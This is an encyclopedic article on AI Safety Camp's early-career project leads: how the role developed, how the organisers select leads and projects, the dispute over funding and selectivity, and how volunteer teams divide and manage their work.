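# Early-career project leads in AI Safety Camp: volunteer research teams without senior mentors

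## What a project lead is and how the role arose

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme in which small teams, mostly of volunteers, spend about three months on projects meant to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. It began in 2018, and its eleventh edition, AISC11, ran from January to April 2026. Each team has a project lead, who proposes the project, chooses the other members, directs the work and does a share of it. Many leads are early in their careers, and the programme does not depend on senior researchers to supervise them.

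People who know the programme disagree about whether this is a good arrangement. The organisers argue that it lets more people try research than senior researchers have time to supervise. They wrote in the fundraising post *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that they were "not competing with other programs for scarce mentor time" and were looking instead for thoughtful leads who might one day become well-recognised researchers. On this view, leads learn to manage research through practice. Opponents argue that inexperienced leads directing even less experienced teams will produce projects of very uneven quality, with nobody around them well placed to catch their mistakes. Some supporters partly agree. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab started as an AISC project, endorsed AI Safety Camp in its fundraiser for the eleventh edition while accepting that "some projects will fail". He defended it as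 a bet on the ones that succeed.

### Lead, mentor and organiser

The fullest description of the job is in *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, the call for applicants that organisers Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen wrote in autumn 2023 for the 2024 edition. The lead suggests a topic and, if a team forms around it, guides the project and tracks its milestones. Linsefors and Ellen treat it as certain that the plan will go wrong at some point, and when it does, the lead decides the new direction. The lead also does project work like everyone else on the team. A lead can use someone else's idea, with a citation, if they understand it and know why it is worth pursuing. Each team also has a coordinator, who schedules meetings and checks how people are getting on with their tasks. The lead can also be the coordinator.

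A mentor can be less involved in a project than an AISC lead. MATS, a selective programme often compared with AISC, pairs each participant with an established researcher. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), a directory of ways into the field, describes MATS as a 12-week full-time sprint with a mentor from a major lab. The participant does the research and the mentor advises, which the mentor can do well without touching the project's code or drafts. For AISC11, by contrast, the organisers required every lead to take an active part and to spend at least ten hours a week on the programme.

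A lead also doesn't have to outrank the team. Erik Leklem, who commented on the fundraising page for AI Safety Camp's twelfth edition, was moving out of a US government career in national security and international affairs when he joined an AISC team. His lead, Ananthi Al Ramiah, was running a project on how the public can influence the deployment of AI. The lead of such a team may know the research question best but know less about government than a team member.

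The organisers run the programme and leave the projects mostly to the leads. They comment on draft plans, decide which ones to accept, publish the list and set the timetable. Linsefors and Ellen told applicants for 2024 that "Your project is totally in your hands" and that the organisers were "just there at the start". They were the only two organisers that year, and they worked unpaid. Part of the programme's money had come from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed they froze what was left of that money, including their own salaries. The staff was again very small for AISC11. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, Ellen is responsible for the projects on stopping or pausing AI and Robert Kralisch for conceptual and technical research, while Linsefors stays on as an adviser.

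Organisers sometimes lead projects too. Ellen and Linsefors each offered one in 2023, and Ellen led a writers' circle in AISC11, so an organiser can be judging other people's plans while running a project of their own.

Team members apply to join a project, and the lead selects among them. They work part-time, usually without pay. When the organisers have had money, they have offered small stipends of $1,500 per lead and $1,000 per team member for the whole edition, to those who said it would help their work. The $500 difference fits the lead's status as a participant with extra duties, which the organisers never treated as a staff job. When they called for AISC11 leads, they had no stipend money and said that any grant that arrived late would go only to people living in low-income countries.

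### From mentors' problems to leads' projects

In the earliest editions, teams chose their own topics. By 2022, the organisers were getting topics from established researchers. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open* advertised "open problems proposed and supervised by mentors", including John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo. It was aimed at people who did not yet feel able to choose a research problem themselves. Participants worked on problems the mentors judged worthwhile, for about one hour on a normal working day and seven on a weekend sprint day.

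In the 2023 edition, the organisers handed that judgement to the leads. They posted fourteen proposals, each under the name of a "research lead", and applicants picked from the list. Their recruiting text still promised newcomers "an experienced research lead", but a year later they offered only "a research lead". The missing adjective is weak evidence that the role had changed, but two other changes made at the same time also suggest it. Leads began reading the team applications themselves, with the organisers helping only where a project drew too many, and the organisers invited anyone with a project idea and some research experience to apply for the role.

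Applications to lead were open to all by autumn 2023 at the latest, when the organisers made that invitation. It is not as clear how they recruited the fourteen leads of 2023, and they may have made an open call then too. *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the version of the 2024 edition's funding case on the forum LessWrong, counts against an earlier open call because it called the research lead format "new".

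A participant in the sixth edition, commenting under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, recalled that established mentors had proposed that edition's projects. The commenter was surprised to be impressed by the later projects, which established mentors had not proposed. This person did not think that even a far larger AISC could replace MATS, but thought it might do for many more people what the sixth edition had done for the commenter.

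The role's title changed more slowly than the role itself. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* still advertised for a "Research Lead" for 2025, but *AI Safety Camp 10*, the list of projects for that same edition, used "Project Lead". By AISC11, the call for applicants also used the new title. The most likely reason is that "research" no longer described every project. One AISC11 lead set out to build a YouTube channel of short videos about the risk of losing control of AI, and another to contact hundreds of people and organisations campaigning against AI's harms. In 2024 the organisers let one person lead two projects, though they advised against it, but for AISC11 they set the limit at one.

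On 4 November 2026, cleverhack listed team applications for the twelfth edition of AISC, due in early 2027, as opening on 13 November and closing on 29 November. The organisers usually accept the leads' plans before they open team applications, so the stage for leads should already have been over or nearly over. The window for teams is shorter than the one for AISC11, which ran from 1 to 23 November. There is no sign of a change in what a lead does. The one relevant plan that AI Safety Camp announced while raising money for this edition was to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more strictly at the application stage, which would change how people become leads more than what they do afterwards.

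### How many projects, and how many hours

Fourteen teams formed in 2023, according to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023). The programme roughly doubled in 2024, when the organisers opened applications for 29 projects. In a later post they reported 26 projects and 130 participants. When the edition ended they counted a record 159 participants, but did not explain the difference from the earlier figure.

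One guess is that the two totals come from different dates; another is that one includes people the other leaves out, such as the leads or people who joined late. A total of 130 people across 26 projects gives five per team, the top of the three-to-five range (including the lead) that the organisers describe as normal in their proposal form. A total of 159 gives just over six. The number of people the model serves per lead or per organiser is therefore best calculated with both totals.

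AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects for 2026. While preparing that edition, AI Safety Camp had mentioned 29 accepted projects, 19 on research and 10 on stopping or pausing AI, so two may have dropped out or run without a public listing. The organisers had hoped for a larger edition, and said in their funding case that they could host 40 projects if they had enough money for stipends.

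The organisers asked team members for ten hours a week in 2023, at least five in 2024 and ten again in 2026. Some 2024 leads probably asked for more, since the organisers let them favour applicants with more time. Funding was also lowest in 2024, though the organisers did not connect this to the reduced hours.

A team member who did the minimum in 2024 worked about 75 hours over fifteen weeks, or roughly two weeks of full-time work. In 2026 the working period was fourteen weeks at ten hours a week, which comes to about 140 hours, or three and a half full-time weeks. A team of five at the 2026 rate has about 700 hours in total, including the weekly meetings and the time the lead spends directing the others. That is enough for a small experiment or a literature review. A MATS participant working full-time would put in a similar number of hours alone in about four months.

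### How junior the leads are

To lead a research project in AISC11, the organisers required applicants to be at least one year into a PhD, to have completed an AI safety research programme, or to have done a research internship with an AI safety organisation, though other research experience could also count. They had set the same requirement for 2024, so they did not lower it as the role became better known. Senior researchers may also apply if leading an online team suits them and their research question.

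Previous AISC editions count as completed programmes, so someone who joined a team in 2024, did the minimum of 75 hours and finished would have met the stated requirement to lead a research team in AISC11, even with no other research experience. The organisers also judge the project plan, so meeting the requirement does not guarantee a place.

The requirements for research projects also don't include leadership experience, so a second-year doctoral student who has only ever worked alone can meet them. For projects aimed at stopping harmful AI development, the organisers required applicants either to have overseen work in the same area or to send a solid plan for recruiting and relying on teammates who had. For example, they would want a project on organising tech workers for collective bargaining only from someone who had done that kind of organising. Research leads, by contrast, can gain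 their first management experience on the job. If the programme trains managers, those who started with no management experience should mostly be found among the research leads.

"Junior" does not describe all of the leads. Among those in AISC11, Dr Waku had been making long videos on AI safety before proposing the channel for short ones. Matt Farr came with a position paper and wanted a team to make its argument more rigorous. A 2025 AI safety conference in Tokyo had accepted an earlier version. Nell Watson's project grew out of Creed Space, an existing open research platform, and she had also offered an AISC project in 2023. The fourteen leads of 2023 included both organisers.

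The organisers have described the leads in two ways. They first wrote of finding people who "at some point could become well-recognized researchers", plainly meaning people who were not yet well recognised. In the later fundraiser for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp called itself "part incubator and part talent funnel", with the incubator for experienced researchers and the funnel for newcomers. Both descriptions come from appeals for money and suit the case the organisers were making at the time.

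The published lists don't show what share of leads are in the first years of their careers, because they give each lead's name and plan but only occasionally mention the person's background. The eligibility rule sets a minimum level of experience, which is little evidence of how much experience the typical lead has. Claims about "junior leads" as a group may therefore not describe most leads.

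## How leads and projects are selected

Applicants with enough experience to lead a project still need the organisers to accept their project plan. For AISC11, this took about five weeks in autumn 2025, most of which applicants spent revising a single document.

### From first draft to decision

Applicants began by writing a draft of their idea on a template, which they did not have to finish. They could submit up to two proposals. AI Safety Camp guaranteed everyone who applied before 28 September at least one call with a member of its team. The organiser whose ideas were closest to the applicant's then helped improve the plan, mainly by commenting on the document. The organisers also asked former leads and up to a handful of other trusted people for comments.

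Applicants had until 19 October to revise their plans. The organisers judged only the revised versions, and AI Safety Camp's published timetable scheduled accepted plans to go online on 1 November. The organisers had used October the same way for the previous two editions, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

This helps people who have never written a research plan, since a poor first draft isn't held against them. It also makes the accepted plan weaker evidence about the lead, because some of the good thinking in it may come from an organiser or a former lead who probably won't be around if the plan goes wrong in February. But the organisers get three weeks to see how someone responds to criticism, which may be a better guide to how that person will lead than the first draft.

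AI Safety Camp listed four criteria in its call for leads for the tenth edition. The first was the project's theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work would reduce the risk from AI. The others were whether a remote team could carry out the plan in three months, what harm the project might do, and whether the lead had the skills, time and commitment to follow through. For the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp again put theory of change first and the plan second.

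One organiser usually decides whether to accept each proposal. For AISC11, AI Safety Camp reported that Kralisch "just managed" to evaluate 31 research proposals and give thoughtful feedback. He accepted 19 (61%). If he did most of this in the three weeks before the final deadline, he evaluated about ten proposals a week. The number of Ellen's projects on stopping or pausing AI doubled, but the organisers did not say how many proposals Ellen rejected.

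Kralisch describes himself as an independent conceptual and theoretical researcher with a background in cognitive science. The AISC11 projects included a study of how AI agents collude in market games and an algorithm for provoking rare, dangerous behaviour in such agents. Nobody is likely to be an expert in all these topics, so the former leads' comments probably matter most on those far from the organiser's field.

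The organiser who coaches an applicant also decides whether to accept the plan. Rejecting a plan must be hard after weeks of helping with it, but Kralisch turned down twelve proposals.

### The template, field by field

AI Safety Camp's template for applicants probably dates from the tenth edition, since its examples are accepted projects from the ninth. The organisers planned to publish the final version of each application, so they told applicants to write for potential team members. Applicants therefore have to use the same document to convince an organiser in October and recruit volunteers in November.

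The longest part begins with the theory of change. The lead of one AISC11 project wanted to build tools that would let social scientists and other empirical researchers test AI systems for dangerous behaviour without engineering skills. The lead argued that easier access would bring in more experts, who would improve the tests, which would lead to better safety decisions and so to less risk. Writing out this chain can reveal that a project would make no difference to the risk even if it succeeded, and it shows a reviewer where to object. In this case, a reviewer might doubt that better tests alone would lead AI companies to make better decisions.

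Applicants also state their assumptions about advanced AI or human society. Two plans can each make sense while resting on opposite assumptions, such as that people can make advanced AI safe and that they never can. A reviewer should be able to see from these statements whether a lead has mixed opposite assumptions without noticing.

Applicants next list the steps of the project, starting with the first. A lead who cannot name a first step has not yet turned the topic into a plan. Applicants then describe what could go wrong and how they would respond, which can reveal that the plan depends on one dataset or one person's cooperation. They also describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project. This should show a lead if even the least ambitious version would need a year of full-time work, far more than a part-time team can give.

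In the output field, leads describe what the project will produce, such as a paper or a web tool, and how the team will share it. The answer can show that a project would leave nothing for anyone else to use. The lead of the AISC11 video project gave a target of 1,000 subscribers, which anyone could check.

In the risks field, applicants describe how their project could make the world worse. The organisers exclude the ordinary risk of failing to finish. They are mainly worried about work that makes AI systems more capable, and they told applicants for the tenth edition that they would reject any project they thought would advance capabilities more than safety. Applicants can only list the dangers they have noticed, so commenters have to notice any others.

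The proposed team size can show that a lead wants more people than one part-time person can direct. Applicants can ask for more than the usual three to five members if it makes sense for the project. The lead of the testing-tools project listed places for eight people, including a research manager to coordinate the others, and the organisers accepted the plan.

Applicants list the skills every member needs, the skills they would love to have on the team, and the skills the project needs that they lack themselves. The last list helps reviewers catch a plan that nobody on the team could carry out. One AISC11 lead wanted to simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, and asked for teammates who could write reproducible code and edit a paper for regulators. Reviewers can check the skills field more easily than most others because they can compare it with the steps in the plan.

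Applicants also give their relevant background and the hours they will commit. The organisers remind them that if they delegate a job such as scheduling and the other person fails to do it, they must be ready to take over. The template has no field for experience of managing people, and none specifically for whether someone else has already done the proposed work. The closest to the latter is the acknowledgements field, where applicants name the people and writing that influenced them. A good researcher who is bad at running meetings could fill in the whole template well, so the organisers would have to notice that weakness on the call.

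### The extra requirement for projects to stop AI

Leads of stop-AI projects need experience overseeing such work or a plan to recruit people who have it. This rule seems to date from AISC11. In their call for the tenth edition, the organisers welcomed such projects but asked every lead for the same research experience.

They did not explain the change. One likely reason is that mistakes in this kind of work affect people outside the team. Members of the AISC11 outreach project, for example, were to write to artists, teachers and religious leaders. A team can't take back a clumsy message, whereas it can keep a failed experiment to itself. A year of a PhD is also poor evidence that someone can build a coalition. The requirement can screen out a lead who has strong views about AI but has never organised anyone.

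The second way of meeting the requirement is weaker than the first because the organisers judge the plan in October, and for AISC11 the leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. When the organisers accept a lead without experience, they are relying on a plan to find experienced people who may not have applied yet. They did not explain in the call what would happen if none applied.

### Linsefors's standard

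Linsefors and Ellen divided the 2024 edition into two streams, and each could accept projects without the other's agreement. Ellen, who believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, accepted only projects aimed at stopping AI progress. Most of the projects were in Linsefors's stream. She described how she chose projects in a comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, their funding appeal of 24 January 2024.

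She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a theory of change that worked under reasonable and self-consistent assumptions, and a downside risk that was not too large. She filtered hard only for the theory of change. Leads had to have thought about AI risk and about why their plan could make a difference, and she discussed this with every lead in her stream.

This standard is low on purpose. A lead doesn't need to persuade Linsefors that the assumptions are true, and she can accept two projects whose assumptions contradict each other. A reviewer who thought one set of assumptions was clearly wrong would reject every project that relied on it.

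Her main reason was that nobody knows which idea will work. She thought there was a significant chance that no one had yet thought of the solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In her view, people have to follow their own ideas to find it, without someone at the top deciding which ideas deserve a try. She called her approach "lets try everything". She was also unsure of her own judgement, having started more research projects than she finished and changed her mind many times.

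This is a good argument against trying to pick winners, but a less convincing one against rejecting weak plans. A reviewer who can't tell which of ten plausible projects will succeed may still see that an eleventh has no chance. Linsefors partly accepted this, since she turned away leads who had no theory of change. She and a stricter reviewer would mostly disagree about plans that are coherent but look unlikely to achieve anything.

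Her other reason was that applicants are adults who can decide for themselves whether the programme is worth their time. The organisers describe it as honestly as they can and require each lead to publish enough detail for others to judge the project. She mentioned one participant in the previous edition who regretted joining because they could have learned more doing something else. She took that seriously, but said she regularly met former participants who had found the programme useful.

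The organisers kept much the same approach for AISC11, after Linsefors had stepped back. They told applicants that every project had a plausible theory of change under some reasonable assumptions, and encouraged them to think for themselves about which ones they believed in.

Publishing the plans is fair to applicants, but it may not improve the projects much. Many applicants are new to the field and have come partly to learn what a good project looks like. For AISC11, they could also fill in one general application for every project instead of choosing between them. Applicants' choices seem to have removed few projects in 2024, when the number fell from 29 to 26, and some of those three may have ended for other reasons.

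### Habryka's evaluation

Oliver Habryka evaluated AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had supported earlier editions. He described the evaluation in the same discussion in early 2024, and thought it was of the 2023 edition. The organisers seemed to him to be relying more on research leads than before, so he gave more weight to who they were and what they planned to do. He looked at the leads and their teams directly.

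Almost none of the leads or research directions excited Habryka. He considered funding only the few teams that did, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He also thought the leads were markedly weaker than in earlier years. He still thought well of the LTFF's earlier grants to the programme, but he didn't think a funder could use what earlier participants went on to do to predict the results of an edition with different leads.

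In their reply, the organisers thanked him for the detail and for being open with them over the years, and they did not dispute his assessment of the leads. They wrote that until then they could only tell donors about an earlier, vaguer answer, in which he guessed that he wasn't "super interested" in most of the projects or in the area devoted to not building uncontrollable AI. His lack of interest in that area suggests that he may have marked some projects down because he disagreed with their aim, regardless of how well their leads might have carried them out.

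Linsefors later replied more generally to funders who turn the programme down. She argued that funders have particular tastes, and that people whose work doesn't suit those tastes will struggle to get money even when many others think the work is good. She also responded to the worry that Ellen's unusual views about AI had lowered the quality of the projects, saying he had not accepted any project that she would have rejected.

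Taste could explain why Habryka was unexcited by the research directions, but it doesn't explain as well why he thought the leads had got worse. He was comparing them with earlier leads by his own standards, and he had liked the earlier editions enough to approve of funding them. His tastes may have changed since then, but he gave no sign of that.

The former participant in the sixth edition who disagreed with Habryka and was impressed by the 2024 projects had looked at them only briefly and had donated €5,000 to the programme. Habryka seems to have looked more closely, but probably at a different edition. He did not name the teams he liked, so others cannot check whether they did better than the rest.

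### What a stricter selector would gain and lose

Suppose an edition has 26 projects, as in 2024. Two are worth 50 units each and the other 24 are worth 1 unit each, for a total of 124. If a stricter selector accepted only 13 of these projects, the edition's value would depend almost entirely on how many of the two most valuable ones were among them.

| Successes kept | Value of the 13 projects | Chance if the selector picks at random |
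|---|---|---|
| Both | 111 | 24% |
| One | 62 | 52% |
| Neither | 13 | 24% |

A selector who cuts the list in half but keeps both successes loses only about a tenth of the value. If the selector drops one success, exactly half the value remains, which is also the average result of picking at random. Reading the proposals carefully is worthwhile only if it does better than random selection.

Habryka considered a much more selective approach, funding a few teams. If he had backed four of these 26 projects, including both successes, he would have kept 102 units with less than a sixth of the projects. A random choice of four would include both successes less than 2% of the time.

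None of the shorter lists is worth more than the full list's 124 units. Selecting fewer projects is better only if each project has a downside, such as using volunteers' time that could have gone to something better. Let *c* be the size of that downside in units per project. The full list is then worth 124 − 26*c*, and a list of 13 with both successes is worth 111 − 13*c*. The shorter list is better when *c* is more than 1, which means that an ordinary project's downside is larger than the value it produces. If the shorter list includes only one of the successes, it is better only when *c* is more than about 4.8.

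People also disagree about how much harm a weak project does. One former participant argued that the worst projects lower the programme's prestige and put off the most competent potential leads, which would make a weak project harmful even if its own team enjoyed it. Linsefors answered that the organisers weren't trying to attract high-profile leads, who could find collaborators elsewhere. They wanted to start worthwhile projects that would not otherwise happen. If she is right that most of the volunteers' time would not otherwise have gone into AI safety, a weak project does little harm and there is less reason to be selective.

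Some evidence suggests that a few projects account for much of the camp's value. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, the organisers counted about $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp, of which roughly $594,000 went to one policy project from the eighth edition, in 2023. Habryka probably evaluated that edition. Grants are a poor measure of value, since they reflect what funders like, but if this project was not among the few he liked, a selector with his tastes would have cut the one that other funders later backed most heavily. If he did like it, that would support his judgement.

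Given this example, the dispute depends mainly on whether reviewers can tell in advance which projects will succeed. Linsefors doubted that she could, while Habryka was confident enough in his judgement to recommend against a grant. Either of them could test this by ranking the accepted plans before an edition begins, keeping the ranking sealed and comparing it with the results two years later. The organisers would lose nothing, because every project would still run.

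### Stricter checks in the twelfth edition

The organisers have since moved somewhat towards stricter selection. When they raised money for AISC11, they wanted to free up time to help applicants examine their core assumptions. They offered to start looking for a third organiser if donors gave more than $40,000 for this kind of work.

In its appeal for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp committed more firmly, promising to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously during the application process. The organisers said they wanted participants to develop stronger research intuitions as well as learn by doing. This might not lead to more rejections, because an organiser could question an applicant's assumptions and still accept the project with a better plan.

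It could also be a real change from Linsefors's standard, which required assumptions to be reasonable and consistent with each other. If the organisers began asking leads why their assumptions were likely to be true, they would be making judgements more like Habryka's about which research directions are promising, and would need more confidence in their own opinions than Linsefors had in hers.

It would also take more time, and Kralisch had barely managed 31 proposals under the old procedure. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 and set a goal of $90,000. The appeal had raised nothing by late January 2026, about six weeks before it closed. The organisers planned to hire another person only if they reached the highest funding level, $180,000 including matched donations.

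It is unclear whether the organizers carried out the stricter evaluation. They set dates for team applications in November 2026, so they presumably went ahead with choosing leads, but they do not appear to have published how many proposals they received or rejected.

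## How leads run a volunteer team

After the organisers accept a project plan, the lead has to recruit people to carry it out. For the 2024 edition, volunteers could apply from 10 November to 1 December, and leads had until 22 December to choose. Linsefors and Ellen wrote in *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp* that leads should interview applicants and select them for their skills, understanding and available time.

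Some leads use the published plan to screen applicants before they apply. In AI Safety Camp's project list for AISC11, a lead named Sahil admitted that the proposal had "an unusual style" and told readers that finding it engaging was a good sign they should apply. Adrians Skapars, who wanted to study when simple monitors of AI models fail, said the project needed very little background knowledge. Almost anyone could apply, so Skapars probably had to rely more on interviews.

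The deadline for volunteers is not strict. Someone answering applicants' questions under AI Safety Camp's 2025 project list said that an application a day late would probably do no harm, because many leads would only start putting their teams together after the closing date. People can apply to any number of projects but join only one team. The same person said this was because people who had been allowed to join two usually ran out of time and dropped out of one. Members must now promise their team at least ten hours a week, though they may still help another team unofficially.

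Some volunteers probably work on more than one team. In AI Safety Camp's published results for 2025, Evan Harris, Fei Xie, Fabio Marinello and Shivam Raval each appear in two teams. A long list of names on a project may therefore include people who gave it much less than ten hours a week.

Leads can also favour applicants they can meet in person. For 2025, the organisers suggested that leads could stay at the EA Hotel, a residence linked to effective altruism (a movement trying to work out how to do the most good), and prefer applicants who could join them there. They warned in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* that leads who did this might miss good applicants from outside the movement.

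### What volunteers get in return

Leads can't use pay or grades to motivate their team members. In 2024, the organisers offered a $1,000 stipend to everyone who opted in, so leads couldn't use it to reward good work. It came to about $13 an hour for a team member who worked the minimum. The organisers also couldn't reimburse software or computing costs that year, so leads who planned experiments had to keep them cheap or find the money elsewhere.

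The main thing leads can offer volunteers is work they want to do. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an account by someone who ran one at Oxford, reports that unpaid peers happily took charge of projects they were excited about and did excellent work on them. Nobody was enthusiastic about putting up posters, setting up rooms or managing attendance lists. The writer found it awkward to manage fellow students because none of them had signed up to have a boss.

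AISC leads have a little more authority than that, because members apply to work on a particular person's project. But they have the same problem with dull work. A volunteer who joined to study deception in AI models may not want to spend a month cleaning data, and then the lead has to do it.

A team can also end up without a common project if its members follow their own interests too far. In 2023, Ellen led a small team whose members "did their own inquiries", according to AI Safety Camp's end-of-camp summaries. Ellen summarised arguments that nobody can control artificial general intelligence. Shafira Noh moved from studying how the Islamic tradition understands machines to studying the Islamic gift economy. A third member wrote explanations for lay readers. The team listed two separate posts and nothing that combined the three inquiries.

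Volunteers can have motives that don't come from their lead. Leklem, the member of Al Ramiah's AISC11 team who was leaving government, wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that he wanted to help shape action on slowing down AI development. He called the programme a great community for newcomers. He wrote this to support the fundraiser while his project was still running, and he did not describe how the team worked.

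Giving volunteers credit takes a lead almost no effort. In 2025, four team members helped Abram Demski revise a paper about when an intelligent system can trust a modified version of itself, and two of them, Paul Rapoport and Norman Hsia, became co-authors. A lead can offer co-authorship only if the project produces a paper or other authored work.

Most weeks, Demski also gave a talk on his research and met each member alone. If each session lasted an hour, they took five hours a week, half of what the organisers ask of a lead. Demski already had a research agenda and a draft paper to teach from, so he isn't a good guide to what a second-year doctoral student could offer. Members may also value what they learn about themselves. Charlie Steiner (2022) interviewed participants and mentors from the older format, and wrote in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* that people had often learned more of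 value about themselves than about AI.

The coordinator checks on people's tasks and may notice early if a member does too little. The lead can then ask the member for more, pass the work to someone else, do it alone or cut the plan. In a team of five where everyone works ten hours a week, one inactive member removes a fifth of the hours, and a lead who made up the whole loss would work twenty hours a week. Cutting the plan is usually the only option a part-time lead can sustain.

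The teams' summaries from 2023 and 2025 don't mention any quarrels or any lead removing someone. This is weak evidence that teams got on well, because they wrote the summaries for publication, and the 2023 page also included an appeal for readers to fund the organisers. The frankest admission on that page is about a lead who did too little.

### When the lead is absent

In 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis led the Cyborgism project, which looked for ways to use language models to extend people's thinking. He fell ill at the start, and afterwards often had to put other commitments first. His team of eleven listed members and four outside collaborators worked on six projects, and members led several of them.

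Robert Gambee's group built a web app that imitated an online forum to show writers what comments GPT might make on a draft post. Henri Lemoine's group made a plugin for a note-taking program that asked users questions to help them think. Peter Hrosso worked on searching through possible texts for a path towards a chosen goal, and Simon Celinder tried to blend the outputs of a small specialised model with those of a larger one. Kanad Chakrabarti wrote two posts with heavy help from GPT. Another group wrote an entry for an alignment contest.

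GPT-4 wrote most of the team's summary, according to a note at the end. The summary's praise for members who "went above and beyond" is therefore close to worthless as evidence, but its list of tools and posts is more informative.

The work probably survived because one person or a small group could finish each piece without waiting for the others. Members also had help despite the lead's absence. They all used the same program for exploring a model's outputs, and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, an outside collaborator very experienced at writing prompts, advised them throughout. Gambee's group started from an existing tool by another collaborator, Gabe Mukobi.

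The team did not report comparing the tools with each other or testing whether any of them helped people think better. These were obvious questions for a project about extending human thought, but no single group among the six was responsible for them, so an active lead would have been the natural person to raise them.

### Dividing the work

Koen Holtman's 2023 team split up its work in a more orderly way. The European Union was preparing its AI Act, which would require companies to manage the risks of certain AI systems, and a committee called JTC21 was writing technical standards for how to do so. Holtman was an active member of the committee. His seven team members and several outside collaborators drafted text that he or others on the committee could propose for the standards.

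They wrote each piece of standards text by taking an idea from the academic literature, such as a way of analysing the risks of a general-purpose model, and rewriting it in the committee's format. The text had to stay within the legal scope of the Act while still addressing the largest risks. A newcomer can learn to write one piece, and another member can check it against the source and the format.

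Holtman's experience was harder to replace. Someone had to know which topics the committee might take up and what wording it could accept, and a lead who wasn't on the committee would also have needed someone else to submit the drafts. The team said it had "proven" that its processes could scale, which is a strong claim after one round with seven members, but it did plan a second phase, open to new people, until the end of 2023.

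The work continued as the AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, a member of Holtman's team, wrote on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page in January 2025 that the EU standards would have been "a lot weaker" without the Lab's work, but he was praising his own organisation and did not say which passages it had changed. Holtman's project was probably the 2023 policy project that later received the most funding, since no other team that published a summary that year was working on policy.

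Some of the 2025 projects divided their work in a similar way. Diogo Cruz's team of six tested ways of getting AI models to give harmful answers over several turns of conversation. They varied the method of attack, the model and the kind of harm, so members could test different combinations at the same time. Masaharu Mizumoto's team of eight generated more than 1,000 moral dilemmas and began collecting people's judgements of them. Dr Waku planned a similar division for AISC11, with each member writing at least one video script and probably specialising in a job such as editing or thumbnails.

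In all of these projects, a member with ten hours a week can complete a piece of the work and see it used. The lead's judgement matters most before they divide the work. If Mizumoto had chosen a poor format for the dilemmas, all 1,000 could have been poor, however efficiently his team worked.

Writing a framework to guide later research is much harder to split among members. Kralisch led an open-ended conceptual project in 2023 with four members, including the coordinator. They assessed two broad approaches to alignment: designing AI that people can understand from the start, and steering training towards good outcomes. They concluded that the first was promising but slow, and that the second might attract researchers who weren't careful enough. Each part of the assessment depended on the others, so members couldn't each write a part alone.

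### Big teams and weekly meetings

Every AISC team is supposed to meet weekly and stay in touch between meetings. In a team of five, a one-hour meeting allows 12 minutes per person. Valentin Slepukhin's 2025 project listed 23 people, so the same meeting would have allowed less than three minutes each. Spending 15 minutes with each of the other 22 instead would have taken Slepukhin five and a half hours a week.

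His team wanted to understand how neural networks process series of numbers governed by differential equations (equations for how a quantity changes). He had argued that this would be easier than interpreting a network that processes language, because the task has an exact mathematical form. The team built several interpretation methods and saw a pattern inside a network that resembled the numerical calculation of a derivative. It published these results in May 2025 as an intermediate report and called them preliminary. The problem may have been hard, and some of the 23 may have done very little, so nobody can conclude from this that a team of five would have got further.

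Other large teams added a layer between the lead and the members. The 2025 edition of Autostructures, a project on new kinds of software interfaces, listed 16 people, including two co-leads and two facilitators. Members first designed interfaces to learn the project's ideas, then split into four sub-projects. Kuil Schoneveld, one of the members, led the project when it returned for AISC11.

Kola Ayonrinde's team of ten, which studied how models represent concepts, had one group in the United States and one in Europe. The American group mostly did individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. This must have avoided a lot of scheduling trouble, and it kept three lines of work moving, but it made the weekly meeting more like a seminar than a planning session.

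Leads can also share meetings between projects. For AISC11, Groundless (2025) advertised Autostructures together with Sahil's project and Matt Farr's, and Farr expected his to share some people and resources with the other two. Linking projects gives members more colleagues to ask for help, but it also gives the leads more to coordinate. All three projects started from unusual ideas about AI, so criticism from a neighbouring team may come from a similar point of view.

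### Changing the plan

Linsefors and Ellen told leads to expect changes, and Jeremy Gillen's 2023 team changed course almost completely. Gillen and five members set out to design variations of an algorithm called the quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction, such as the top 10%, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the highest-scoring action. The random choice is safer if the score is slightly wrong, since the highest score may be a result of the error. The tendency to select overestimated options by choosing whatever looks best is known as Goodhart's curse.

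Gillen started with the idea that an AI system uncertain about its goals would have reason to hold back in this way. The team spent most of its time examining whether that was true, working through the foundations of the subject and small invented examples. It concluded that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because maximising expected value is always the right choice if the system's beliefs about what people really value are well calibrated.

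Suppose a system gives plan A a score of 10 and plan B a score of 6, but scores for plans as strange as A are usually twice as high as they should be. A system that corrects for this will count A as 5 and choose B, which is still maximising. Without that correction, it will choose A because its starting belief about the scores is wrong. The team found that some systems are very sensitive to such beliefs.

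The change was reasonable, because there is little point in improving a safeguard before knowing when anyone needs it. It also meant that five volunteers who had signed up to work on an algorithm spent about three months on philosophy instead, which some may have liked less than others. The team's report appeared on 27 June 2023, according to LessWrong's list of posts about AI Safety Camp.

One member, Benjamin Kolb, returned to the original subject in 2025. He led a team of five that built practical versions of the quantilizer and compared them with a common method, which rewards an AI system for a high score but penalises it for moving away from a reference pattern of behaviour. Quantilizers also need such a reference, and the team had trouble finding test cases with a suitable one. Its quantilizers did better than the common method in both cases it found, one in a classical setting with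 many steps and one with a language model. Kolb's plan was probably easier to follow because the 2023 team had already spent months on the theory.

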